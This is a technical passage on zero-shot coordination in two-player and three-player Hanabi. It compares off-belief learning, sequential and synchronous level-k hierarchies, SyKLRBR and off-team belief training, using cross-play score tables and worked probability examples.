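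At the start of a game, every 1 is playable. If the partner holds a green 1, the agent names its rank, because the partner then knows the card is playable. Naming the colour would tell the partner only that the card has a 3 in 10 chance of being playable.

Now suppose it is later in the game and the partner holds a green 4. The green pile shows a 3 and the other piles are lower. Both spare green 1s and the spare green 2 are in the discard pile, which leaves four green cards unaccounted for: a 3, two 4s and the 5. Naming the colour gives the card a 50% chance of being playable. All ten 4s are unaccounted for and only the two green ones are playable, so naming the rank gives it a 20% chance. This time the agent names the colour first.

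The first hint therefore carries more than its literal content, because a level-1 agent is more likely to give it when the card is playable. The next belief model learns this from the games it trains on. In the earlier example of the green card, the literal chance that the card is playable is 22%. Suppose that level-1 agents name the colour half of the time when such a card is playable and a tenth of the time when it isn't. A level-2 player then believes that the card is playable with a probability of

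$$\frac{\frac{2}{9} \times 0.5}{\frac{2}{9} \times 0.5 + \frac{7}{9} \times 0.1} \approx 59\%.$$

In the training example, a successful play was worth 12, a failed one 10, and keeping the card 11. With a 59% chance of success, playing the card is worth about 11.2 on average, so the level-2 player plays it right away and her partner doesn't need to give a second hint.

Further levels strengthen the convention. A level-2 agent expects its partner to play the card after such a hint, so it has a reason not to name the colour when the card isn't playable. If it now names the colour of an unplayable card only 2% of the time, a level-3 player who hears "green" believes the card is 88% likely to be playable.

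Self-play also turns habits into conventions, but those habits can start from accidents of training. When levels are added to off-belief learning, the habits start from the odds of the game, which are the same for every designer, so agents from separate runs can develop the same conventions.

It also limits which conventions can develop. Experienced human players teach each other a signal called a finesse, in which a hint about one card means the partner should play a different one. A level-1 agent has little reason to give such a hint, so its games contain hardly any pattern for the next level to learn. Even at level 5, only 0.28% of plays come right after a colour hint that pointed out a different card. Fukushima and Puphal suggest that a hierarchy built on a fixed base policy may be unable to express such signals, though five levels are too few to be sure.

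### Scores by level

Hu and colleagues trained agents at each of four levels to play two-player Hanabi, using five different seeds per level, and evaluated each pairing over 5,000 games. For comparison, they trained Other-Play agents with the same network design. The last two columns show scores with two unfamiliar partners, one that tends to signal with ranks and one that tends to signal with colours.

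| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With Rank Bot | With Color Bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 |
| Level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 |
| Level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 15.99 | 18.74 |
| Level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 15.61 | 20.68 |
| Level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 |

Even at level 1, a team can get nearly 21 of the 25 points with practically no conventions. Conventions add about 3 points in self-play, and most of that gain comes from the step from level 1 to level 2. By level 4, the agents score almost the same as Other-Play agents when playing with their own partners, and 2 points more when playing with strangers.

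The gap between self-play and cross-play grows with each level, from 0.07 points at level 1 to 0.34 at level 4. As in the pet game, the growth probably comes from training noise that builds up from one level to the next. The last step improves cross-play by only 0.08 points, about as much as the uncertainty in the scores.

Fukushima and colleagues got similar results when they ran the first released agent of each level for 1,000 games. In self-play, the first four levels averaged 21.09, 23.45, 23.97 and 24.05. The fifth averaged 24.16, so the gains had nearly stopped by then.

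The advantage over Other-Play is larger with three players. Hu and colleagues trained ten runs of each method and formed teams whose members all came from different runs, which they found harder than teams with two copies of the same agent. The cross-play score rose from 20.41 at level 1 to 22.50, 22.85 and 23.02 at levels 2, 3 and 4. Other-Play scored 17.36 in cross-play, although its self-play score of 23.98 was higher than that of any off-belief level. Adding a third player increased the gap between Other-Play's self-play and cross-play scores from 2.4 points to 6.6, but left the gap at level 4 almost unchanged.

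### What players know about the cards they play

How much players know about a card before they play it roughly indicates how much they rely on conventions. At level 1, players knew both the colour and the rank of more than 60% of the cards they played, and only the rank of roughly another 28%. Hu and colleagues inspected these rank-only plays and found that many were safe anyway. For example, a card that must be a red 3 or a green 3 is playable if the red and green piles both show a 2.

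Some of the other plays were gambles. Level-1 agents give so many hints that they often run short of tokens. Late in the game, they sometimes play a card they know nothing about, but only if they have more than one life left.

At higher levels, players know less about the cards they play but make fewer mistakes. In the games that Fukushima and colleagues ran, the share of played cards that had received at least two hints fell from 56% at level 1 to 38% at level 5. The failure rate fell from 6.3% at level 1 to between 2% and 3% from level 3 on, while the convention gap widened from 1.6 to 21.7 percentage points. Higher-level agents often rely on a single hint, which saves the token that a second hint would use.

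### One partner who names ranks, another who names colours

Hu and colleagues tested how well the agents cope with others' conventions by pairing them with two agents whose conventions are opposite. Rank Bot, the rank-hinting agent mentioned earlier, was picked at random from their five Other-Play agents. Most Other-Play runs end up with this kind of convention, which is why Other-Play scores 22.81 with Rank Bot.

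Color Bot signals playable cards by naming their colour. Other-Play rarely produces such an agent by itself, and only one of the twelve runs in the original experiments did. Hu and colleagues therefore gave the agent an extra reward for every colour hint during the first half of training and removed it for the second half. The extra reward also tended to create arbitrary conventions. They got more consistent results when they also hid the partner's last action from the agent's observations.

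All four off-belief levels score higher with Color Bot than with Rank Bot, and the difference grows from 2.4 points at level 1 to 7.3 at level 4. Moving from level 1 to level 2 raises scores about equally with both bots, by more than 5 points each. Level 2 agents have learned that a partner's hints usually concern useful cards, which is true of both bots. From level 2 to level 4, scores with Color Bot rise by another 3 points, while scores with Rank Bot fall by 1.5. The fall is probably real, but its size is unclear given the uncertainties of 0.30 points at level 2 and 0.59 at level 4. Scores with a human proxy keep rising over the same levels.

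Fukushima and Puphal provide more direct evidence of what the later levels learn. They counted how often agents played a card immediately after a hint had pointed it out:

| | Level 1 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Plays right after a colour hint on the card | 18.1% | 40.4% |
| Plays right after a rank hint on the card | 36.9% | 24.3% |

At level 5, 41.1% of plays after a colour hint should fail by the literal odds, but only 0.8% do. These plays account for about three quarters of the convention gap at that level. In effect, the agents have adopted the rule that a colour hint marks a card as playable. After a rank hint, the failure rate is only 12 percentage points below the literal odds, compared with 40 after a colour hint.

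This is consistent with Hu and colleagues' finding that the highest level plays about as many cards known only by rank as cards known only by colour. Players can tell from the literal odds alone that many cards known only by rank are safe, so they need no convention to play them.

The level-1 figures may also explain why level-2 agents came to play cards after a colour hint rather than a rank hint. If level-1 agents often name the colour first and the rank second, their partners will mostly play cards right after a rank hint, as they do in the table. Level-2 agents could then act on the earlier colour hint without waiting for the rank. This is a guess, and early plays of 1s, which need only a rank hint, must account for some of the plays that follow rank hints.

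The agents depend heavily on the rule once they learn it. When Fukushima and Puphal stopped level-5 agents from playing a card right after a colour hint on it, the average score fell from 24.10 to 22.07, and the agents played many of these cards a turn later instead. When the researchers blocked all plays of cards that only colour hints had pointed out, the score fell to about 18.3, below the level-1 score. These losses are upper limits on the rule's value, because the agents weren't retrained and might have learned to compensate if they had been.

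The main conventions are also much the same in every training run. Plays beat the literal odds by the most in the same situations in all five runs. The size of the advantage varies little between runs in frequent situations, but more in rare ones. In one rare situation at level 4, it ranged from 18 to 48 percentage points.

Zero-shot coordination requires reproducible conventions, but these work better with some outside partners than with others. A designer should stop at level 2 if they expect partners like Rank Bot, but continue to level 4 if they expect partners like Color Bot. If both kinds are equally likely, the average score rises from 17.4 at level 2 to 18.1 at level 3 and stays there at level 4.

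Two bots are too few to tell how the agents would do with rank-based or colour-based partners in general. The bots also differ in more than the type of hint they give most. Color Bot doesn't directly observe its partner's last action, so it may rely less on the timing of hints and more on what they have revealed about each card. That could make Color Bot easier to play with for reasons unrelated to colour.

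### When partners stop at different levels

Designers could also agree on off-belief learning but stop at different levels. Fukushima and Puphal tested every pair of the five levels for 1,000 games, using one released agent per level. Level 1 scored 21.09 with a copy of itself and 21.37 with level 2, but it scored lower with levels 3, 4 and 5, getting 19.33 with level 5.

The higher-level agent causes much of the trouble by reading too much into literal hints. When a level-1 partner names a card's colour and the agent plays that card at once, the play fails 13.3% of the time for a level-5 agent and 4.6% for a level-2 agent. With partners at their own level, both fail on 1% of such plays or fewer.

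Levels 2 to 5 play much better together. Averaged over all 25 combinations of training runs, scores ranged from 22.84 for levels 2 and 5 to 23.80 for levels 4 and 5. These scores are close to what the lower level gets with its own partners, which suggests that each level mostly builds on the conventions of the one below instead of replacing them. Designers therefore don't need to agree on an exact number of levels, as long as none of them stops at level 1 while the others go on.

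## Level-k training in deep reinforcement learning

Level-k training, like off-belief learning, starts from a player that picks legal moves at random. Each new agent then partners with the agent one level below and learns from ordinary games with real cards and real rewards. Unlike off-belief learning, this does not require a belief model for every level or a simulator that can swap a player's real hand for a sampled one.

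An agent trained this way assumes that its partner has played one level below it so far and will continue to do so. Cui and colleagues note that the Other-Play team had already tried such a hierarchy in Hanabi without success. Their own experiments, with five levels and five training runs per method, suggest that the idea was sound and that the earlier attempt failed because of its training schedule.

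### Three ways to train a hierarchy

Sequential k-level reasoning trains one level at a time, following $\pi_k = \mathrm{BR}(\pi_{k-1})$. The level-1 agent trains with the random player for 24 hours. Level 2 then trains with the frozen level-1 agent for another 24 hours, and so on up to level 5. Each best response is approximate because a recurrent Q-learning network learns it by trial and error. The network treats its partner as part of the environment, like the shuffle of the deck.

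Synchronous k-level reasoning trains all five levels at once, each on its own machine. A central server holds the latest version of every agent, and all the agents start with random weights. The machine for level $k$ then repeats these steps for 24 hours:

1. It downloads the latest version of level $k-1$ from the server.
2. It simulates thousands of games in parallel between level $k$ and this partner.
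3. It updates the weights of level $k$ 50 times to raise its score in such games, while the partner's weights stay fixed.
4. It uploads the new version of level $k$, which the machine for level $k+1$ will download in turn.

Every level trains for 24 hours on either schedule, so the synchronous agents have no advantage in training time. They are even at a disadvantage in the first hours, when their partners can barely play.

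Synchronous k-level reasoning with a best response (SyKLRBR) adds one more agent to the synchronous hierarchy. This agent trains at the same time as the others, with partners from every level, and it is the one that designers would actually use. Most of its partners come from the top of the hierarchy. With five levels, the share of games with a level-$j$ partner is

$$w_j = \frac{e^{-1}}{(5-j)!},$$

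which is a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1, counted down from level 5.

For comparison, Cui and colleagues also trained a synchronous cognitive hierarchy, in which each agent's partners come from all the lower levels. Here they use a Poisson distribution with a mean of 2, counting levels up from the bottom, and leave out the random player when training agents above level 1. The table shows the training partners of each agent at the top of a five-level hierarchy.

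| Partner | Level 5, k-level reasoning | Level 5, cognitive hierarchy | SyKLRBR's best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random player | none | none | under 1% |
| Level 1 | none | 37% | 1% |
| Level 2 | none | 37% | 6% |
| Level 3 | none | 20% | 18% |
| Level 4 | 100% | 6% | 37% |
| Level 5 | none | none | 37% |

The published shares for the cognitive hierarchy don't quite match the stated formula, which would give about 33%, 33%, 22% and 11% for levels 1 to 4. In both cases, at least two thirds of the partners are at level 1 or 2.

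### Deep cognitive hierarchies

The plan of training all levels in parallel comes from Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. They called their version a deep cognitive hierarchy and used it mainly to speed up training, because agents trained one after another each have to relearn the basics of the task. They fixed the number of levels in advance and ran a separate process for each player and level. Each process trained its agent with a mixture of other agents and regularly saved a copy for the other processes to use. It also adjusted the mixture, giving more weight to agents that earned more reward while keeping a minimum share for every agent.

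Lanctot and colleagues tested this in laser tag, where two players with a limited view move around a map and score by hitting each other with a light beam. They trained pairs of agents in the usual way, then matched agents from runs that differed only in their random seeds. On three maps, these mismatched pairs earned 34%, 63% and 72% less than pairs that had trained together. With ten-level hierarchies, the losses fell to 5.5%, 8.2% and 15%. Five levels did nearly as well as ten on the map where they compared the two.

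Laser tag is partly competitive, so these results are weaker evidence about teams that share one reward. In a cooperative task where both players had to reach their destinations, ordinarily trained agents lost only 2% of their reward when paired with partners from other runs, and the hierarchy lowered the reward that agents earned with their own partners from 109 to 90. Lanctot and colleagues also found a possible drawback of parallel training in a small poker game, where the hierarchy stopped getting closer to equilibrium fairly early. They suspect that the slightly outdated copies caused this. Their laser tag experiments did not compare parallel with sequential training of the same levels. Cui and colleagues later made that comparison.

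### Cross-play scores from level 1 to level 5

The table gives the average cross-play scores in two-player Hanabi, for partners at the same level from different training runs.

| Level | Sequential k-level | Synchronous k-level | Synchronous cognitive hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.82 | 4.55 | 4.33 |
| 2 | 10.08 | 15.67 | 15.79 |
| 3 | 13.10 | 20.67 | 19.51 |
| 4 | 14.18 | 21.05 | 20.57 |
| 5 | 17.17 | 22.14 | 21.42 |

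Synchronous training scores 5 points higher than sequential training at level 5. SyKLRBR's best response adds about one more point, for a score of 23.29.

Some cells of the table should agree, so the differences between them help show how noisy the scores are. Level 1 trains with the same random player under every schedule, yet its scores range from 3.82 to 4.55. Level 2 trains only with level-1 partners in both synchronous hierarchies, and its two scores differ by just 0.12. Differences of several points between schedules are much too large to be noise of this kind.

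### Why level 1 scores only four points

Level 1 of off-belief learning scores 20.85 in cross-play, about 16 points more than level 1 of the k-level hierarchy. As in the pet game, the difference comes from what the agents expect of their partners. A level-1 agent in the k-level hierarchy has only played with a partner that ignores hints, so it has no reason to use a turn to give one, and two such agents tell each other little when they play together.

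Level-1 agents also learn very little from their training games, because their random partner soon loses all the team's lives. They average 0.03 points with this partner, so hardly anything they do changes the result. Off-belief agents avoid this problem by playing their training games with copies of themselves.

The level-2 agent is the first whose partner reacts to information. Its level-1 partner has seen many random hints and has some idea of which cards are safe to play after them, so a level-2 agent can earn points by hinting. Cui and colleagues don't describe how each level plays, but the scores fit this account. Under synchronous training, a level-2 agent scores 9.95 with the level-1 agent it trained with and 15.67 with another level-2 agent, which gives useful hints in return. Level-k training takes three levels to reach 20.67, roughly what off-belief learning achieves at its first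 level.

From level 4 on, the pattern reverses. A level-5 agent scores 23.47 with its level-4 partner but only 22.14 with level-5 agents from other runs. At these levels all the agents play reasonably well, and it matters more that each one learned to respond to a partner one level down. Even agents from different runs do better if their levels differ by one, since level 5 scores 23.16 with level-4 agents from other runs. Two designers could exploit this by agreeing that whoever moves first uses level 5 and the other uses level 4, but zero-shot coordination is supposed to work without such arbitrary divisions of roles.

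### What goes wrong in sequential training

If every best response were exact and unique, the two schedules would produce the same agents. Level 1's partner never changes, so level 1 would converge to one policy, then level 2 would converge to its response to that policy, and so on. The 5-point difference must therefore come from how networks learn an approximate response.

Sequential agents learn to play with one particular network. At level 5 they score 22.77 with the level-4 agent they trained with, nearly as high as the synchronous score, but 17.04 with level-4 agents from other runs. They lose all their lives in 19.8% of games with these unfamiliar agents, compared with 0.4% with their training partner. Synchronous agents lose all their lives in 0.6% of games with unfamiliar level-4 agents.

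Those lost games account for most of the points a sequential agent loses with unfamiliar partners, roughly 4.5 of 5.7 if it would normally have scored about 23 in them. The 19.8% figure is very uncertain (±18.0 percentage points), so some pairs of runs probably fail constantly while others hardly fail at all.

Cui and colleagues examined the action values of agents about to lose their last life. In more than 90% of cases, the agent assigned a positive value to the play that ended the game and negative values to discarding and hinting. These values made no sense, because the play wiped out the team's score and the other moves were safe. They concluded that the agent had reached situations unlike anything in its training, where a network's estimates can be arbitrary.

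This failure differs from that of ordinary self-play agents, which do very well with copies of themselves. Level-5 sequential agents average 16.97 with copies of themselves and 17.17 with agents from other runs. Each agent trained only with the level below, so a copy of itself is as unfamiliar as an agent from another run. Comparing only self-play and cross-play scores would show no gap, which might suggest that these agents have no private conventions. The problem appears only when they play with their training partners.

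The pet game suggests how the schedule could prevent such conventions. If the light codes at higher levels arose because a level-2 Bob never got a turn, training both players at once would help. When Bob starts training, Alice hasn't yet learned to end the game and sometimes uses the light at random, so Bob learns that the light carries no information and that he should quit for 0.5. As long as his network doesn't forget this, the next Alice has no arbitrary reaction to exploit.

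### Testing the entropy explanation

Cui and colleagues attribute the benefit of synchronous training to entropy, or randomness. A partner that keeps changing is more random over the whole of training than any single version of it. For example, two versions may each have a fixed move for a given situation, but if those moves differ, the average of the two versions chooses between them at random. In their account, this extra randomness leads the agent into a wider range of situations, so fewer partners can surprise it later. It also makes the partner's actions less informative, so the agent has to rely more on the literal content of hints.

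Suppose a level-4 agent has a quirk: it discards its newest card when its partner's oldest card is playable, and its second-newest card otherwise. The partner's oldest card is playable 30% of the time. A level-5 agent that trains only with this frozen partner learns that the newest-card discard makes its own oldest card certain to be playable. Under synchronous training, the quirk might point one way in 60% of the games and the opposite way in the other 40%. The same discard then raises the chance only to

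$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.6}{0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.7 \times 0.4} \approx 39\%,$$

which is usually too low to risk a life. The level-5 agent never adopts the code, so it doesn't misread a stranger's discard.

To test the second effect, Cui and colleagues trained belief models to predict hidden cards from games played by level-1 agents. One model learned from games played by the final level-1 policy, which is the partner a sequential level-2 agent trains with. The other learned from games played by ten versions of the policy saved during training, which are closer to the partners a synchronous level-2 agent trains with. The cross-entropy, a measure of prediction error, was 1.58 for the final policy and 1.70 for the ten versions, averaged over three seeds with an uncertainty of 0.01. If these are averages per card in natural logarithms, which seems likely, the true card was typically given a probability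 of about 21% with the final policy and 18% with the ten versions.

So hidden cards are harder to predict from the play of a changing partner. This must be true if the explanation is right, but it could have other causes. Agents early in training may give fewer useful hints or lose their lives sooner, which would leave less literal information to predict from. The comparison would be more convincing if it subtracted the error of a model that uses only the literal information in the same games.

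The test also shows no sign of overfitting to one partner before level 3, but synchronous training is already 5.6 points ahead at level 2. Sequential level-2 agents score 7.15 with level-1 agents from other runs and 6.66 with their own. At level 3, the score falls from 17.99 with the familiar level-2 agent to 12.62 with unfamiliar ones. Learning one partner's private habits therefore can't explain the lead at level 2, but meeting a wider range of situations might.

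It is also unclear how long the benefit of changing partners should last. The learner trains on a store of its most recent 131,072 games, so games with its partner's early versions gradually drop out. Cui and colleagues observe that policies at higher levels change less and become stable towards the end of training. A level-5 agent could then start to overfit to a partner that has almost stopped changing. Perhaps it avoids this because it has already learned good general habits, but then the order of learning would matter as much as the total amount of randomness.

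One way to find out would be to train each level with saved versions of a finished partner, or with a frozen partner that sometimes moves at random. Either would add variety without training the levels together. The closest evidence is from self-play experiments by Forkel and colleagues, in which a larger entropy bonus nearly closed the gap between self-play and cross-play in two-player Hanabi. This makes it quite plausible that randomness during training suppresses private conventions, although those experiments used a different algorithm and had no levels.

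### Why mixing in lower levels hurts

In the human experiments, a player who expects a mixture of shallow reasoners often predicts a group better than one who expects everyone to reason one step less than she does. In Hanabi, the mixture does worse, with the synchronous cognitive hierarchy scoring 21.42 at level 5, compared with 22.14 for synchronous k-level reasoning. It also scores lower with Rank Bot (15.12 versus 15.90) and especially with Color Bot (14.13 versus 17.21).

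The likely reason is that a level-5 agent in the cognitive hierarchy rarely practises with good partners. With the published weights, its average partner is just below level 2, and more than a third of its partners are level-1 agents, which can barely cooperate. Cui and colleagues compare the level-5 agent's performance to that of a level-3 agent in the k-level hierarchy.

They add that a mixture makes the hints an agent receives less reliable and gives it less reason to give hints. Suppose a hinted card is playable 90% of the time when the hint comes from level 2 or above, but only 22% of the time, the chance given only the hint's literal meaning, when it comes from level 1. If all levels hint equally often and 37% of partners are at level 1, the average is about 65%. A recurrent network may work out its partner's level during a game, but it has to make its early decisions without knowing.

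The human models are meant to predict a real population, where shallow reasoners are common. In cross-play, the partner is another fully trained agent, so training with level-1 partners prepares the agent for players it will never meet. Even so, the synchronous cognitive hierarchy beats sequential k-level reasoning by more than 4 points in cross-play, so the schedule matters much more than whether the agent trains with one partner or a mixture.

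### What the best response adds

SyKLRBR also trains with a mixture of partners, but their average level is about 4. Cui and colleagues argue that this variety teaches the agent to adapt during a game, since it has to respond differently to partners of different strength. SyKLRBR scores higher than level 5 of the same hierarchy in cross-play (23.29 versus 22.14) and with Rank Bot (17.01 versus 15.90). Its gain with Color Bot, from 17.21 to 17.62, is smaller than the uncertainty in either score. It also does slightly better with a human proxy.

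Some or all of these gains may come from an extra level of training rather than from adaptation. The best response trains with level 5 in more than a third of its games, so it is partly a level-6 agent. The step from level 4 to level 5 added 1.09 points in cross-play, and the best response added 1.15. An ordinary level 6 might have done just as well, but the experiments don't include one.

### Requirements and scores compared with off-belief learning

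The next table compares what each method requires besides the game itself and how well its agents play with partners they didn't train with. The off-belief agents are at level 4 and the k-level agents at level 5.

| Method | Special requirement | Cross-play | With Color Bot | With Rank Bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | List of symmetries | 21.77 | 4.05 | 22.81 |
| Off-belief learning | Simulator that can start from a sampled state | 23.76 | 21.78 | 14.46 |
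| Sequential k-level | None | 17.17 | 14.80 | 12.36 |
| Synchronous k-level | None | 22.14 | 17.21 | 15.90 |
| SyKLRBR | None | 23.29 | 17.62 | 17.01 |

(The paper on off-belief learning lists the same sequential agents with their two bot scores swapped. Synchronous training comes out ahead with both bots either way.)

Hu and colleagues' Other-Play paper defines a symmetry as a way of relabelling states, actions and observations without changing the rules or rewards. In a room with a goal in the centre, for example, swapping left and right doesn't change the task. Hanabi's colours can be relabelled in 120 ways, and anyone who knows the rules can list them. Finding all the symmetries of an unfamiliar task is computationally hard, and some tasks have none.

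Off-belief learning doesn't need symmetries, but it does need a simulator that can continue a game from a hand the player never held. This is easy in a computer card game but would be much harder for robots learning in a real warehouse, where nobody can rewind the scene and move the hidden objects. K-level agents only need to play the task from start to finish with the partners that the designer supplies.

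SyKLRBR has a simpler set-up than the off-belief agent but scores about half a point lower in cross-play. The off-belief agent scores 4.2 points higher than SyKLRBR with Color Bot and 2.6 lower with Rank Bot, so its average of 18.1 is only slightly above SyKLRBR's 17.3. SyKLRBR scores about equally with both bots, which suggests that it relies less on one particular kind of hint. This balance would probably be safer for an agent that might be paired with either bot.

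The methods also have different guarantees. Off-belief learning has a single correct policy for each base policy, and training only has to approximate it. Cui and colleagues say that a k-level hierarchy should in principle depend only on the random player at the bottom. But there can be ties for the best response, and the benefits of synchronous training come from the learning process itself, including how fast the partners change. Independent implementations with different learning rates or exchange intervals might produce agents that differ more than these five runs of one program.

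### Synchronous hierarchies since 2021

Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, train agents to join partners who already have conventions. As a baseline, they use a two-level version of SyKLRBR, replacing the random level-0 player with agents from separate training runs, each with its own fixed convention. The agents learn to recognise and follow conventions, whereas the original method started from random play to avoid them.

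Their tasks are much simpler than Hanabi. In one, two agents repeatedly choose an action and score when they match. In the other, they move around an open space and score by meeting at one of several landmarks. The options are either all worth the same or worth different amounts. Some test partners stick to one option, and others can adapt to several. The table gives each agent's score as a percentage of the maximum possible with that partner, averaged over three seeds.

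| Task | Partner | SyKLRBR | ConventionPlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, equal values | Fixed | 77.5 | 77.3 |
| Matching, equal values | Adaptive | 87.2 | 89.8 |
| Matching, different values | Fixed | 41.7 | 59.7 |
| Matching, different values | Adaptive | 59.1 | 75.2 |
| Meeting, equal values | Fixed | 98.9 | 98.6 |
| Meeting, equal values | Adaptive | 98.9 | 98.8 |
| Meeting, different values | Fixed | 94.3 | 96.1 |
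| Meeting, different values | Adaptive | 81.1 | 88.8 |

The two methods perform similarly when all options are equally good. When some are better, the baselines often stick with the first convention that works, even if the partner could have followed a more valuable one. In the matching task with different values, SyKLRBR does worse than an agent trained only with the fixed-convention partners, which scores 47.8 with fixed partners and 65.4 with adaptive ones.

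Sriraman and colleagues avoid this by training their agent with followers of limited ability, each of which knows only some of the conventions. The agent learns to try a valuable option first, watch whether its partner follows, and defer to the partner if it doesn't. But in the matching task with different values, two of these ConventionPlay agents score 60.4 together, while two SyKLRBR agents score 91.7. Both ConventionPlay agents may be trying to lead, though the paper doesn't examine this.

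These results show that practising with several levels isn't enough to teach an agent to lead a flexible partner towards a better option. They don't test whether synchronous levels prevent private conventions, since conventions were there from the start.

The entropy experiments of Forkel and colleagues are a more direct challenge. Their self-play agents with the larger entropy bonus score over a point more than SyKLRBR in two-player Hanabi cross-play, and training them requires no hierarchy, list of symmetries or special simulator. Part of this gain may come from their newer code, network and learning algorithm rather than from the choice of method. A fair comparison would train a synchronous hierarchy with the same code, which nobody appears to have done.

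## Belief errors, unfamiliar partners and different implementations

Off-belief learning should have an advantage over these other methods because, in theory, each base policy leads to exactly one correct policy. But trained networks only approximate that policy, and Hu and colleagues attribute the differences between their higher-level runs in the pet game to rare states and growing noise.

### How a chance error becomes a code

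The rare state in the pet game is probably the one in which Alice uses the light. A level-1 Alice hardly ever does this, so a level-2 Bob has little evidence about what it means.

Suppose Bob's belief comes from counting 100,000 games played by level-1 agents at a temperature of 0.5. Alice turns the light on in only about eight of them. She is equally likely to do this for a cat or a dog, but eight games split evenly only 27% of the time. Otherwise, one pet appears in at least five of the eight games, and Bob believes it is at least 62.5% likely when the light is on. He prefers guessing to quitting above 52.5%, so in almost three quarters of training runs he learns to guess when the light is on, and chance determines which pet he names.

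If Bob says "dog" when the light is on, Alice can earn 10 by turning it on for dogs, more than the 5 she gets for removing the barrier. The next belief model then trains on games in which the light means a dog, so Bob's mistaken belief at level 2 becomes correct at level 3. In another run, the same light means a cat.

Hu and colleagues suggest a higher temperature or stronger regularisation, which limits how closely a network can fit its data. At a temperature of 1, Alice turns the light on in about 800 of the 100,000 games, and the chance that Bob's count misleads him falls from 73% to about 15%. However, the higher temperature also makes both players choose worse actions more often.

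### Belief models in unfamiliar positions

Neural networks are most reliable on inputs that resemble their training data. Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs between training and use. *Off-Team Learning* (Cui et al., 2022) identifies two places where this shift affects off-belief learning.

At level 1, the belief model learns from random players, who score close to zero on average. The simulator then uses the belief model in games played by $\pi_1$, which reaches 20 points by the end of training. Its training data contains hardly any of the positions that arise in such games.

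Some of the resulting errors are easy to detect. If a hint has shown that a card is green, for example, a sampled hand that makes it red is invalid. Cui and colleagues measured how often the model produced a valid hand in a version of Hanabi with two lives instead of three, where random teams lose even sooner. In one set-up, the simulator could sample ten hands and reject invalid ones. In the other, harsher set-up, it sampled a single hand and used it even if invalid, blanking out the public information about any contradictory card. The ordinary belief model produced a valid hand on only about 83% of turns in the harsher set-up.

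### Training beliefs on another policy's games

Training the belief model directly on games played by $\pi_1$ would bring back the inferences that off-belief learning is supposed to exclude.

Off-team belief learning avoids this by using two policies. The model should represent beliefs about a target policy $\pi_T$, but it should be accurate in the positions that a behaviour policy $\pi_b$ reaches. At level 1, $\pi_T$ is the random player and $\pi_b$ is $\pi_1$. The aim is to find the belief model $\hat{\mathcal{B}}$ that minimises

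$$\sum_t \sum_i \mathbb{E}_{\tau^i_t \sim P(\pi_b)}\Big[L\big(\hat{\mathcal{B}}(\cdot \mid \tau^i_t),\, \mathcal{B}_{\pi_T}(\cdot \mid \tau^i_t)\big)\Big],$$

where $L$ measures the difference between the model's belief and the correct one. Each history counts in proportion to how often $\pi_b$ leads to it. If $\pi_b$ spends a fifth of its turns with 15 or more points on the piles, those turns make up a fifth of the total weight. In ordinary belief training they would have almost none.

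Nobody can look up the correct belief for each of these histories, so the method builds its training data from copies of the game:

1. The players follow $\pi_b$ in a real game.
2. At each turn, the current belief model samples a hidden hand that fits a player's history.
3. The simulator copies the game with the sampled hand, and $\pi_T$ chooses the next move in the copy.
4. The belief model trains on the history and the hidden cards in the copy.
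5. The real game continues with a move chosen by $\pi_b$.

Before the first move, beliefs depend only on the deck, so they are the same for every policy. If the model is accurate at one turn, the copy has the right distribution of hidden cards for the next, so the model can become accurate turn by turn.

Errors can spread in the same way. The weighting is also approximate, because the last move of each training history comes from $\pi_T$ instead of $\pi_b$. Cui and colleagues call their methods rough heuristics that don't converge to exact solutions. They also warn that $\pi_T$ may itself make strange moves in positions it rarely encounters. This can happen at higher levels, but not when $\pi_T$ is random.

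The belief model now has to train on games from a policy that is itself still training using that model. Cui and colleagues therefore trained all the models at once, and every 50 training steps they updated the copies exchanged between models. Half of each belief model's training games were ordinary games played by $\pi_T$, and the other half were off-team.

The table shows cross-play scores in two-life Hanabi. The figures in brackets give the gap between self-play and cross-play as a percentage of the self-play score.

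| Level | Ordinary beliefs | Off-team beliefs | Ordinary beliefs, harsher set-up | Off-team beliefs, harsher set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.17 (0.84%) | 21.05 (0.05%) | 16.71 (1.56%) | 21.15 (0.09%) |
| 2 | 22.92 (2.18%) | 23.41 (0.56%) | 21.24 (4.28%) | 23.48 (0.38%) |
| 3 | 23.05 (3.27%) | 23.76 (0.46%) | 22.53 (4.43%) | 23.83 (0.33%) |

With off-team training, the model produced a valid hand on more than 99.5% of turns in both set-ups. The gap shrank by a factor of about 4 to 17, and every cross-play score rose. The largest gain, 4.4 points, came from a task the researchers altered to make covariate shift worse, so the gains of 0.5 to 0.9 points in the milder set-up better indicate how much the method normally helps. Validity is also a weak test of a belief model, because a model can produce only hands that fit every hint and still produce some of them far too often.

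In the harsher set-up, the level-1 agents with ordinary beliefs score more than 4 points below the off-team agents, yet they do almost as well with unfamiliar partners as with their own. Their belief models presumably fail in similar ways, so their policies remain compatible. A small gap between scores with familiar and unfamiliar partners therefore shows that different runs learn compatible policies, but these may be far from the policy the theory describes.

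### Practising in a stranger's games

Covariate shift also affects the trained agent when a new partner leads it into unfamiliar positions, as happened to the sequential k-level agents that needlessly lost their last life.

Off-team off-belief learning trains the agent with other partners. In the real game, the agent follows its own policy $\pi$ and its partner follows $\pi_b$. Training weights the error at each history by $P(\tau^i \mid \pi^i, \pi_b^{-i})$, the probability that this pair of policies reaches that history. The learning target does not change, and $\pi$ still chooses the partner's reply in the copied game.

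If the agent trains with Rank Bot, it sees many games with Rank Bot's rank hints, but its learning targets come from hands sampled as if the base policy had given those hints. The agent learns the value of its actions in these positions under its usual beliefs, without learning Rank Bot's convention.

The first experiment used normal three-life Hanabi, and agents at each level also practised with agents from the levels directly above and below. One version trained the belief models on the same wider range of games. The table again gives cross-play scores, with the gap in brackets.

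| Level | Ordinary | Off-team | Off-team, with broader belief training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.50 (0.42%) | 21.31 (0.19%) | 21.61 (0.32%) |
| 2 | 23.75 (0.46%) | 23.72 (0.17%) | 23.78 (0.21%) |
| 3 | 24.10 (0.41%) | 24.10 (0.17%) | 24.22 (0.17%) |
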